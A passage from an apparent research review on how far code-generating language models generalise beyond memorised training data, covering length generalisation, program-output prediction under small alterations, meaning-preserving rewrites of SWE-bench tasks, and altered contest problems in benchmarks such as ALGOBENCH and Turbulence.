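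Longer routes were much harder for the model. This could be because a long route is more likely to contain a difficult stretch, or because the model could not combine stretches that it could solve on their own. To find out which, the researchers split each long route into two parts, both within the training length, and tested the model on each part separately.

| Result | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
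|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when tested separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, among those with both parts correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The share of routes with two solvable parts hardly fell, but success at completing those routes fell by more than 20 percentage points. A model that could always join two parts it had solved would have completed at least 79.6% of the longest routes. Tong and colleagues call this problem recursive instability.

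When routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data, success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 steps made performance worse. The routes of 32 or 34 steps helped by bringing the target length within the training range, so the improvement does not show that the model can extend a rule beyond that range.

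The researchers applied reinforcement learning to partly trained models, giving a reward of 1 for a shortest route and 0 for anything else. The resulting models never outperformed the best model trained on worked examples, either on new maps or on longer routes. However, prolonged reinforcement learning did not damage performance, whereas repeated passes over the same worked examples eventually did.

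Extra computation when answering also had a limited effect. Taking the shortest of ten attempts raised success at every length, but success still fell steeply as routes grew longer. With ten attempts, the model trained by reinforcement learning did only about as well as the other model did with one.

The choice of training examples mattered more. With the same small number of examples, a model trained on one solution to each of many problems reached 94% success on new maps, while a model trained on up to 32 solutions to each of fewer problems reached 82%. The training problems also had to cover enough of the map. When they used only 4% of its locations, success on new maps never rose above 29%, however many ways the researchers paired those locations. With 32% of the locations, it could reach 91%.

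Tong and colleagues checked this result on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, using about 1,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems about gains and losses. Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the examples covered as many types of problem as possible, but only to 72% when they included ten solutions to each of a smaller number of problems.

### When a general rule is simpler than a shortcut

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) propose in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer tends to learn the simplest procedure that fits its training data. They use this to explain when a model's method will extend to longer inputs, which researchers call length generalisation. On their account, the model will generalise if the simplest procedure is the general rule, but will learn a shortcut if one is simpler and fits the data equally well.

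Zhou and colleagues use RASP-L to measure how simple a task is for a transformer. RASP-L is a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step as often as an input requires. It also forbids most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of a sequence, because a representation of position learned from short inputs may not work for long ones.

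Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can express the solution.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them while failing elsewhere.

The third condition explains how a model could learn `spread_rule` instead of `spread_complete`. If no training example contains an empty list, both programs fit the data perfectly, and `spread_rule` is shorter. A lookup table like `spread_lookup` would also fit, but it grows with every example, so it is the least simple of the three when the training set is large. The route-finding model may similarly have learned a rule that works only up to about 20 steps, since nothing in its training data penalised that limit.

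Copying a sequence takes one line of Python, but it is not always simple for a transformer. If every symbol in the sequence is different, a transformer can look up the symbol it has just written and write the one that follows it. This works at any length, and models trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly. If the sequence contains only two symbols, each repeated many times, the last symbol written appears in many places, so the model must keep track of its position. In the experiments, it failed to do this on longer sequences.

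The theory also suggested how to improve results. On ordinary addition, models did no better than chance once the problems were five or more tokens longer than in training. Zhou and colleagues then had the model write its answer from the last digit to the first, the order in which people carry, and added markers to show which digits belonged together. With these changes, most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit. Because the theory predicted this improvement, it has stronger support than if it had only been fitted to known results.

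The link between short programs and generalisation to longer inputs remains a conjecture. Researchers can show that a short program exists by writing one, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that even a short program may be hard to learn, because a large transformer starts training with a chaotic mixture of computations. Network design also matters. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers that adjust their number of steps to the difficulty of the problem generalised to longer inputs better than standard designs did.

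A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can in principle carry out any computation, but Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, show that it may not learn to do so in a way that works on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Their result, which assumes an idealised learner with a fixed set of symbols, predicts eventual failure on any problem outside a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve.

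The format of the reasoning can remove this barrier. Kraus and colleagues prove that a model can learn to simulate any computer program at any length if it has a unique label for each place in memory and records every change of value. Similar formats also helped existing models with up to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to work out a variable's final value after many assignments, and comments in the code recording each change made correct answers more likely.

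*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general formula or algorithm can give a sufficient length of training example for every task that a transformer can represent. A bound exists for fixed-precision transformers, but it is exponential. These are worst-case results, and particular tasks may need much shorter examples.

### Predicting what unfamiliar code does

The small models in the arithmetic and route-finding experiments answered without written reasoning. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) tested ten full-sized models, including some that reason at length, in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*. The researchers did not know the models' training data, so they had to infer which programs were familiar to the models.

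Each model read a short program and an input and predicted the output. One set of programs contained 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, written by GPT-4o and probably familiar to the models. Another contained 100 programs drawn at random from a small list-processing language, which had so many possible programs that any particular one was unlikely to be in the training data.

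The researchers then made one small change to each program that affected its output. For example, a standard binary search for 5 in the list `[1, 3, 5]` returns its position, 2. If the loop condition changes from `left <= right` to `left < right`, the search stops too early and returns −1. A model that recognises binary search without following the code will still answer 2. Yang and colleagues call it reversion when a model gives the answer that belongs to the other version of the program.

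| Model | Common functions | Common, altered | Reversion on altered | Random programs | Random, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 95.7% | 3.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

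DeepSeek-Coder, the oldest of these models, answered more than half of the altered common functions as if they had not been altered. The alteration made no difference on random programs, which have no familiar answer. The reasoning models, QwQ-32B and o3-mini, were nearly perfect on everything. QwQ-32B is the same size as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so size alone does not explain the improvement.

o3-mini could still tell familiar code from unfamiliar code, but the difference no longer affected its accuracy. When the researchers showed it both versions of a common function and asked it to choose the one it was more confident about, it picked the original 97.4% of the time. With random programs, it picked the original about half the time.

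The study also suggests that newly published code can follow familiar patterns. GPT-4o correctly predicted 89.4% of the outputs of contest solutions published after its training cutoff, but only 79.6% after a small alteration.

These results weaken the case that large models only retrieve and blend familiar examples, at least for reading short programs. They are weaker evidence about writing code, and the best models scored so close to 100% that the tests could not show where those models would start to fail.

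### From small models to coding agents

Voigt and colleagues suggest that high scores on public benchmarks often reflect how closely the tasks resemble material in enormous training sets. Their experiment does not test this, because it includes no large model. The low success rates in their tables are for small networks that had to produce an exact formula from a list of numbers in one go, without step-by-step reasoning, which they name as a limitation.

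A coding agent given the same task could run each candidate program on the 1,000 examples and discard the wrong ones. With this check and ten attempts, even the small diverse model would solve 47.1% of its own test set, compared with 19.3% in one attempt. An agent could also write a short script to try all 7 million programs in turn. The script would solve every task in the experiment, including those with unfamiliar structures, even if the agent could not guess the structure.

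The same applies to route-finding. An agent with access to the map can write a standard search algorithm that handles routes of any length, instead of working out each move itself. *LLM-Aided A\* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs* (2026) notes that models which write programs for such problems avoid the limitations they have when solving them directly. A model's failure to carry out a long procedure internally is therefore poor evidence that it cannot write code for that procedure. Finding routes this way would not show that the model could invent a search algorithm, since textbooks and public code contain many.

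The limit on reinforcement learning may not apply to coding either. Tong and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning helps most when a good answer is hard to produce but easy to check. In their experiment, finding a shortest route was almost as easy as checking one, whereas running a set of tests is often much easier than writing code that passes them.

Tools help less when there is no quick way to check a result or there are too many options to try. An agent that designs a large program still has to choose a structure, and the arithmetic experiment gives some reason to expect more trouble with unfamiliar structures than with unfamiliar behaviour. Voigt and colleagues propose combining models with evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps the best. AlphaEvolve, a system that has found new algorithms, already works this way.

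## Rewriting a known task without changing its meaning

A meaning-preserving rewrite changes how code or a task is written but leaves its behaviour and correct solution the same. Suppose an agent can repair `spread_rule`, a function that crashes on an empty list. A researcher renames the function to `width` and its input to `values`, then asks for the same repair. The function still crashes on an empty list, and the same change fixes it. An agent that works from what the code does should succeed as often as before, while one that recalls the original's fix may succeed less often.

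Like other tests that change a task, rewriting it without changing its meaning needs no access to the training data and works on benchmarks that have already leaked. Because the requirement stays the same, a model cannot fail by overlooking a new one, as it could when Zhang and colleagues changed the correct answer.

### Other reasons for a lower score

A model can score lower on rewritten tasks even if it did not rely on memory of the originals. The rewrite may have made the task harder, even for a programmer who never saw the original. The drop may also be due to chance, because an agent's success varies from run to run.

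People find rewritten code harder too. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares small language models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the outputs of short functions in an earlier study. The students were right 40.5% of the time on the original code, 38.7% when the names were uninformative, 34.2% when extra control code obscured the order of execution, and 31.1% with both changes. The students had presumably not memorised the functions, so the changes are unlikely to have lowered their accuracy by disrupting recall.

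Some rewrites add difficulty on purpose. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) routed imports through chains of four extra files, placed decoys beside the file that needed fixing, and moved constants into separate data files. The programs behaved as before, but an agent had to read more of the project to understand them. Across eight models, the average resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%. These results would be a poor estimate of memorisation because they measure how well agents piece together scattered information, as Li and colleagues intended.

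Chance is easy to underestimate when each version of a task gets only one run. If an agent solves a task in 80% of its runs, it will pass the original and fail the rewritten version 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), even if the rewrite has no effect.

### Early tests on single functions

Researchers first used these rewrites on models that read or wrote single functions. Henkel and colleagues applied them to models that write captions for code, and the ReCode benchmark altered the descriptions and code given to models that write functions. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reviews this work and extends it to newer models, which had to predict the output of short Python functions.

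Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 99.2% on the original functions. Replacing the variable names with common but irrelevant ones lowered Gemini's score to 98.4% and GPT-5.2's to 75.8%. When the code's structure was changed, for example by swapping operands or inserting unused code, Gemini scored 95.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 76.4%. Two models with the same benchmark score can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on the way the code is written.

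GPT-5.2's score may have dropped after the rewrites because the model had been recalling memorised answers. *When Names Disappear* (2025), another study of output prediction, suggests that variable names can trigger recall of memorised pairs of code and output. But GPT-5.2's score also fell, from 99.1% to 76.2%, when Spiess and colleagues left the functions unaltered and told it to track data types and consider error messages. That was about as large a drop as the rewrites had caused. The near-perfect score therefore depended on the benchmark's exact form, including the wording of the prompt, but Spiess and colleagues do not establish whether this was because the model had seen the benchmark.

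Comparing old and new tasks can help to show whether a model scores lower after a rewrite because it had memorised the original or because the rewritten code is harder to understand. Harder code should lower scores on both old and new tasks, while the loss of familiar cues should lower them mainly on tasks the model could have seen in training. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, made this comparison with two collections of Java bugs, the long-established Defects4J and GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023. They used nine kinds of rewrite that human judges had rated as natural, because earlier work had found that unnatural code caused many of the changes in models' answers.

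| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, rewritten | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% |

All seven models in the study did worse on the rewritten Defects4J bugs, but two of the three models tested on GitBug-Java did not do worse on the rewritten bugs. This comparison is weak because it uses only 15 to 37 of the newer GitBug-Java bugs per model. The models' training data ended in October or November 2023, so the newer bugs were less likely to be in it, but some may have been.

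The way bugs were selected also exaggerates the drops. De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten tries at the original version. A single lucky fix of the original is therefore enough to include a bug, while bugs fixed only in the rewritten version are left out. Models will tend to score higher on the originals even if rewriting has no effect, especially weak models that rarely fix anything.

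Another result does point towards memory. The researchers measured how predictable each original file was to four open models, as a rough sign of familiarity. The drops were largest for the most predictable fifth of the bugs. For three of the models, they also grew again for the least predictable code, so familiarity was not the only influence.

### Renaming and rearranging whole projects

An agent working on a full project sees far more familiar material than a single function contains, including file paths, class names and the layout of each file. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built SchrodingerRepo to disguise these cues in SWE-bench Verified.

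Following OpenAI's example, they first tested how much the models recalled without access to the code, the developers' fix or the tests. Human experts split each issue's description into pieces, from broad to specific. A model received the task's identifier and a few of the broadest pieces, then more in each round. After each round, the experts looked for correct details that the prompt had not supplied. They recorded whether the model had recalled the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, or specific lines of the patch or tests.

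Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, so the 18% figure is stronger evidence that the models had seen the solutions.

SchrodingerRepo then changes each task at four levels:

1. **Issue description.** One language model rewrites the description, and another checks that no requirement has been lost.
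2. **Names.** The system replaces the project's own names for files, classes, functions and variables. It leaves Python's built-in names and those of outside libraries alone.
3. **Order.** It shuffles the functions and classes within a file, but keeps any definition that another one needs in advance ahead of it.
4. **Implementation.** A model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form without fixing the bug.

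The second level works on parts of names, so that related names stay related. Django's `QuerySet` class, which represents a set of results from a database, might become `LedgerSuite`, with `Ledger` replacing `Query` and `Suite` replacing `Set`. Any other name that contains `Query` gets `Ledger` too. The files on disk keep their original names. A translator changes what the agent sees and converts its commands back before they run, so the final patch can go through the benchmark's usual tests.

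For the third and fourth levels, Chen and colleagues ran each project's tests after the rewrite. They kept a version only if the tests for existing features still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. At these two levels, they rewrote only the files or code involved in the developers' fix to limit the cost. Human reviewers also checked 100 random tasks at each level to confirm that the original and rewritten versions posed the same problem and gave the same information.

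Each task had three rewritten versions, and the researchers averaged the results. All the models ran in the same simple harness.

| Model | Original | All four levels | Drop in points | Drop from renaming alone | Increase in actions, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 116% |
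| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | not tested | 81% |

Gemini ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall, so its drop of 14.4 points is not comparable with the others, which range from 6.0 to 11.2 points. Renaming had the largest effect of any single level, and for DeepSeek it lowered the score as much as all four levels combined. Rewriting the issue description made almost no difference.

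None of the four was among the strongest models of 2026. GPT-5.1 had successors, and the other three were small or fast versions. All four scored well below the best published result on the benchmark, so these figures do not show how much a leading model's score would fall.

The two models that the researchers analysed in detail used 81.6% and 83.6% of their extra actions on the rewritten tasks to move through folders, search, read files and run small probes, and few to edit or test. In the original version of one Django task, the agent searched for a method name that resembled the one in the issue and found the faulty code almost at once. In the rewritten version, `get_%s_display` had become `render_%s_label` and the folders had new names. The agent submitted the same patch but took 217 actions instead of 37.

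This extra searching is consistent with the models having already learned how the original projects were organised. But names also describe what code does. A programmer who had never used Django could guess that `QuerySet` relates to queries, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. Renaming may therefore remove a useful description as well as a memory cue, and the results on SWE-bench Verified alone cannot separate the two effects.

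### The same rewrites on tasks newer than the model

To test whether the rewrites made tasks harder in general, Chen and colleagues applied all four levels to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini was released, so the model could not have memorised their solutions. If misleading names were enough to make the model fail, its score should have fallen on these tasks too.

| GPT-5.4-mini | Tasks it may have seen | Tasks newer than the model |
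|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, original | 46.8% | 17.27% |
| Pass@1, rewritten | 35.6% | 17.27% |
| Increase in actions | 76% | 8% |
| Increase in text read | 255% | 22% |

Pass@1 did not change. The rewrites still made the agent take more actions and read more text, but these increases were far smaller than on the older tasks. This is the best evidence in the study that the drop on SWE-bench Verified came from lost familiarity.

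The result needs repeating on a larger scale. It covers one model, which solved only about 19 of the 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved about a quarter fewer tasks after the rewrites. The same proportional drop on the newer tasks would be four or five tasks, which random variation could hide. The newer tasks were also much harder for the model, and the few it could solve may have been simple enough for it to solve however they were rewritten.

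The control also does not establish what the model was already familiar with. A new task can come from an old project, and the researchers note that effort rose more on well-known, long-standing projects. A model that has learned Django's layout from years of public code has an advantage on a Django task even if it has never seen the fix. That knowledge is useful to anyone who works on Django, but it will not help with a company's private code.

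### Measuring the drop with repeated runs

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, concentrate on the problem of chance. They created VDL (Variant Distribution Language), a small programming language for stating which rewrites to apply, where and with what probability. Each run of a VDL program produces a different variant of the same project. Their measure for one task is

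degradation = p(original) − E[p(variant)]

where p is the chance that a single run resolves the task, and E is the average over all the variants that the program could produce. A degradation of zero means that the rewrites make no difference on average.

Neither term can be observed directly, so the researchers ran each agent 20 times on the original task and once on each of 20 variants. If 18 of the original runs and 16 of the variant runs succeed, the estimated degradation is 0.90 − 0.80, or 10 percentage points. This is too small to count as evidence on its own, because with 20 runs on each side, only a difference of about 25 points or more can be distinguished from zero.

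Running each variant once may seem careless when agents are so variable, but it is the most efficient choice. Suppose there are R runs in total, with K on each variant. The variance of the estimated success rate on variants is

variance = (K × σ² + ν) / R

Here σ² is the variance in the chance of success between variants, and ν is the average variance between runs on the same variant. For a fixed number of runs, the result is smallest when each variant is run only once (K = 1). With σ² = 0.04, ν = 0.12 and 20 runs, the typical error is about 9 percentage points for 20 variants run once each, but nearly 13 for four variants run five times each.

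The team wrote 14 kinds of rewrite. Nine change existing code:

- swapping the two branches of an if-statement
- splitting a condition that contains "and" into two nested ones
- reversing a comparison
- adding a double negation
- rewriting a for-loop
- unrolling one step of a while-loop
- swapping the operands of an operation such as addition
- renaming local variables
- splitting a piece of text in two

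The other five add code with no effect: a condition that is always true, redundant error handling, an unreachable block, an unused piece of text, and a method that does nothing. The last two are decoys that contain words from the issue, so an agent that searches for those words will also find useless code.

Each variant uses three of the 14, chosen at random. For example, the first function below could become the second after the system swaps the branches, adds an unreachable block and inserts an unused piece of text:

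```python
def spread(xs):
    if xs:
        return max(xs) - min(xs)
    else:
        return 0

def spread(xs):
    note = "empty list"
    if False:
        temp = 0
    if not (xs):
        return 0
    else:
        return max(xs) - min(xs)
```

Such changes are harder to make safely in a large project than in a single function. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is harmless for numbers but changes the result for text, so the system makes the swap only when it can determine the types. Mahmud and colleagues tested each kind of rewrite at every eligible place in three projects, and all of the roughly 43,000 tests gave the same results as before. They also checked every variant against its task's own tests before giving it to an agent.

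The experiment covered 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved all 54, which left room for scores to fall. The researchers reran the original versions for the comparison, so a lucky first success did not count towards the result. They tested four models in two harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and OpenCode, which has more tools and can delegate work to other agents. Across the two benchmarks, this made 16 configurations and 17,280 runs in all.

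The resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations. In six, the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result in 16. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro. The intervals are approximate and may be slightly too narrow. A stricter method that holds for any sample size has a margin of 7 to 8 points, which is larger than any drop in the study. The evidence for an overall decline is therefore stronger than the evidence for a drop in any one configuration.

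No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest drop of the four models there, but 5.2 points in OpenCode, the largest. Opus in mini-SWE-agent lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of this variation is probably chance, since most of the drops are small. Still, Qwen's robustness in one harness is no good reason to expect the same in another. The ranking of models by resolve rate hardly changed after the rewrites, so an ordinary leaderboard would not have shown these drops.

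### Small average drops and large individual ones

Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of Opus's average drop of 6.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Success rates on those three tasks fell by nearly 40 points on average, while rates on the other 23 fell by about 2.5 points.

If this pattern is real, the average doesn't predict well how a model will do on any particular piece of work. Most users would notice nothing, but for a few, an agent would often fail at a task it usually handled because of how the surrounding code was written. A benchmark with few tasks could easily miss such cases, or exaggerate the overall problem if it happened to include several.

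The individual cases are uncertain, however. Of the 432 pairings of a task with a model and harness, only 14 had an interval that excluded zero, and chance could produce up to about 22. The three largest drops were picked out after the experiment, so they would probably be smaller in a repeat. Some results went strongly the other way, including a task on which one agent's success rate rose by 55 points. Many more runs on the suspect tasks would show which drops are real.

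Records of individual runs suggest how a rewrite can cause a failure. In one, Opus searched for a word from the issue and was misled by decoys that contained it. In another, Kimi K2.5 wrongly blamed a failed test on a piece of text that the system had split, and submitted an incorrect patch. Clutter could cause either mistake in a project the model had never seen.

There is another reason to doubt that VDL's drops mainly reflect lost recall. OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, so recall should have produced smaller drops there. The average drops, in percentage points, were larger:

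| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| OpenCode | 1.65 | 3.65 |

VDL also leaves most familiar cues in place. It renames only some local variables, so an agent still sees `QuerySet` and Django's usual folders. SchrodingerRepo found its largest effect when it replaced those names. This may help explain why VDL's drops are generally smaller, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

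SchrodingerRepo is better suited to detecting reliance on familiar projects, because it disguises the whole project and includes a comparison with newer tasks. VDL gives a more reliable estimate of how much ordinary variation in code affects an agent, because it separates that effect from run-to-run chance. Neither team has applied project-wide renaming to both old and new tasks with 20 or more runs of each version, an experiment that could measure how much of an agent's success depends on familiarity.

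## New algorithms, unfamiliar languages and other projects

A model can do well on rewritten tasks and still depend on its training data, because a rewritten task has the same solution as the original. Other tests change what the model must produce. They alter a problem so that the usual algorithm fails, require a rare programming language, or use a different kind of task or a private codebase. Most of these changes also make the work harder, so a lower score can reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

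### Problems that defeat the original algorithm

*ALGOBENCH* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) starts from 300 programming-contest problems with known solutions and changes each one so that the original algorithm no longer works. Some changes raise the input size until that algorithm is too slow. Others let the data change between questions, alter the quantity to be optimised, or add a condition that breaks a shortcut.

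In one source problem, the task is to find the sums of various stretches of a fixed list of up to 100,000 numbers. The usual solution computes running totals first, so that each sum takes one subtraction, however long the stretch. For the list 3, 8, 1, 5, the totals are 3, 11, 12 and 17, so the last three numbers add up to 17 − 3 = 14.

The changed problem allows up to 200,000 numbers and 200,000 operations. Each operation either adds an amount to every number in a stretch of the list or finds the largest number in a stretch. Subtracting running totals can't give the largest number, and an addition near the start of the list changes almost every later total. Updating all the totals after each addition could take 200,000 × 200,000 = 40 billion steps.

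The new reference solution uses a data structure called a lazy segment tree. It stores the largest number in the whole list, in each half, in each quarter, and so on down to single numbers. For 3, 8, 1, 5 it stores 8 for the whole list, 8 for the first half and 5 for the second. To add 4 to the last two numbers, the program raises the second half's maximum from 5 to 9 and records that both numbers have gone up by 4. It applies this increase to the individual numbers only if a later operation needs one of them separately. The maximum of the whole list becomes 9. Because each operation touches only a few dozen stored values, the whole job takes millions of steps instead of billions.

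A language model drafted 1,212 modified versions of existing problems, of which 598 passed four checks. The original solution had to fail on the modified problem, and a new solution had to match the output of a slow but reliable program on at least 1,000 small inputs. The new solution's time and memory use had to grow no faster with input size than intended, and the modified problem's wording had to differ enough from the original's.

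Besides pass@k, Song and colleagues report several measures of how a program solves the problem:

- OptT is the share of submissions that are correct and whose running time grows no faster than the target. OptS adds the same condition for memory.
- TrapRate is the share of wrong submissions that reuse the source problem's algorithm.
- ConSens is the fall in pass@1 between the smallest and largest input limits in a family of problems.
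- GapT compares how quickly running time grows with how quickly it should grow.

For GapT, the researchers time each program on inputs of increasing size n and fit the results to

T(n) = c × nᵃ × (log n)ᵍ

The exponent a is about 1 if doubling the input roughly doubles the running time, and about 2 if it quadruples the running time. GapT is the geometric mean of the ratios of each program's exponent to the target exponent. If the target is 1 and two programs have exponents of 1 and 2, GapT is √(1 × 2), or about 1.41. A GapT of 1 means that the programs match the target exponent on average.

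The table shows results for models that wrote their code directly, without a request to reason first.

| Model | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, changed | TrapRate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.3% | 44.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 50.0% | 19.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.5% | 55.8% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 45.0% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.0% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% | 55.8% | 19.2% |
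| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.5% | 56.5% | 12.8% |

The evidence is strongest for the last two models, which Song and colleagues tested on 52 problems each. The ranking of the five older models is not very reliable, because the team fully verified them on only 11 problems, and one problem changes a score by about 9 percentage points. A second table in the paper also shows no drop for GPT-4o, which scores 72.7% on both the original and the changed problems.

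The large drops for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 could occur because the changed problems are unfamiliar, because they are harder, or both. A lazy segment tree is harder to write than a list of running totals, for people as well as models. A fairer comparison would include unaltered contest problems that are as hard as the changed ones. The lazy segment tree is also a textbook method, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a model picks the right known algorithm and does not require it to invent one.

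Publication dates give some evidence that familiarity matters. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024, while its score on the changed versions fell only from 44.2% to 40.7%. If the 2024 problems were simply harder, the changed versions should have become harder too. But even for 2024, GPT-4o scored 23 points lower on the changed problems than on the originals, and much of that gap may be because the changed problems are harder.

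The researchers also examined 400 failed submissions from GPT-4o by hand. In 42.3% the model had used the old algorithm, and in 21.8% it had a relevant idea but the program was too slow. Ordinary bugs accounted for only 9.0%. The automatic TrapRate for GPT-4o is 19.7% in the main results but averages 40.0% in a breakdown by type of change, so it's unclear how often the model used the old algorithm.

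Asking the models to reason before writing code recovered part of the loss. GPT-5.4 rose from 55.8% to 69.9% on the changed problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 56.5% to 74.1%. Showing the models the most similar source problem helped about as much, but it also made them more likely to reuse that problem's algorithm, which appeared in 27.5% of GPT-5.4's wrong answers, up from 19.2%.

One ALGOBENCH problem also shows how tests can accept the wrong algorithm. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. The models wrote programs that repeatedly took the item with the highest value per unit of weight. These programs passed every test, giving a Pass@1 of 100%, but this rule can miss the best set. Suppose the bag holds 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth 9, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth 7 each. The rule takes the 6 kg item, which leaves no room for another,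 so the total is 9. The two lighter items would have fitted together and given 14. OptT on this problem was zero because the verifier checks the code for evidence of the required algorithm.

OptT is higher than pass@1 for several models, including Claude Opus 4.5 (60.9% against 56.5%). OptT counts only correct submissions, so it could not exceed pass@1 if both covered the same submissions. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show how many correct programs were too slow.

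### Many versions of one question

ALGOBENCH makes large changes to a problem, but Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson of Imperial College London make very small ones in *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. Their benchmark, Turbulence, has 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or other values. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list from position p₁ to position p₂. Filling in 1 and 8 gives one question, and 100 and 200 another. Each version has a different correct program, which is not true of meaning-preserving rewrites, but anyone who can write one of these programs should be able to write them all.

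Each Turbulence template has its own tests and reference solution, which change with the values filled into the template. Turbulence also runs the submitted program and the reference solution on random inputs and compares the results.

The researchers ask each question several times and compute three scores. Suppose a model answers three versions of a question five times each and gets 5, 3 and 0 answers right:

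- The accuracy score is the share of all answers that are correct, here 8 of 15, or 53%.
- The correctness-potential score is the share of versions with at least one correct answer, here 2 of 3, or 67%.
- The consistent-correctness score is the share of versions with only correct answers, here 1 of 3, or 33%.

Correctness potential resembles pass@k, and consistent correctness resembles pass^k. The three scores together can distinguish a model that makes occasional random mistakes from one that always fails on particular values.

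Honarvar and colleagues collected 1.32 million answers from 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model solved some templates only in part. Minimising the randomness of the models' output made some of them more consistent but had little effect on accuracy, so chance was not the only cause of the failures. The researchers argue that a model that could truly reason would not solve the even-number question for many positions but fail for 100 and 200.

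As with rewritten tasks, one answer per version is too few to rule out chance. A model with a 95% chance of solving each version would have less than a 1% chance of solving all 100. Repeated failure on the same values is much harder to explain by chance. The models in the study are several generations old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

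Researchers can also test generalisation by keeping the algorithm and changing the language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses 80 problems that range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. The best models solve all 80 in Python or JavaScript. In the benchmark, models must write the same programs in five esoteric languages, which were designed as curiosities and which almost nobody uses for real work.

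Brainfuck has eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters that the computer reads in any of several directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. Sharma and Chopra counted about 685,000 GitHub projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

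A short Brainfuck program that prints the letter A shows why these languages are difficult:

```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

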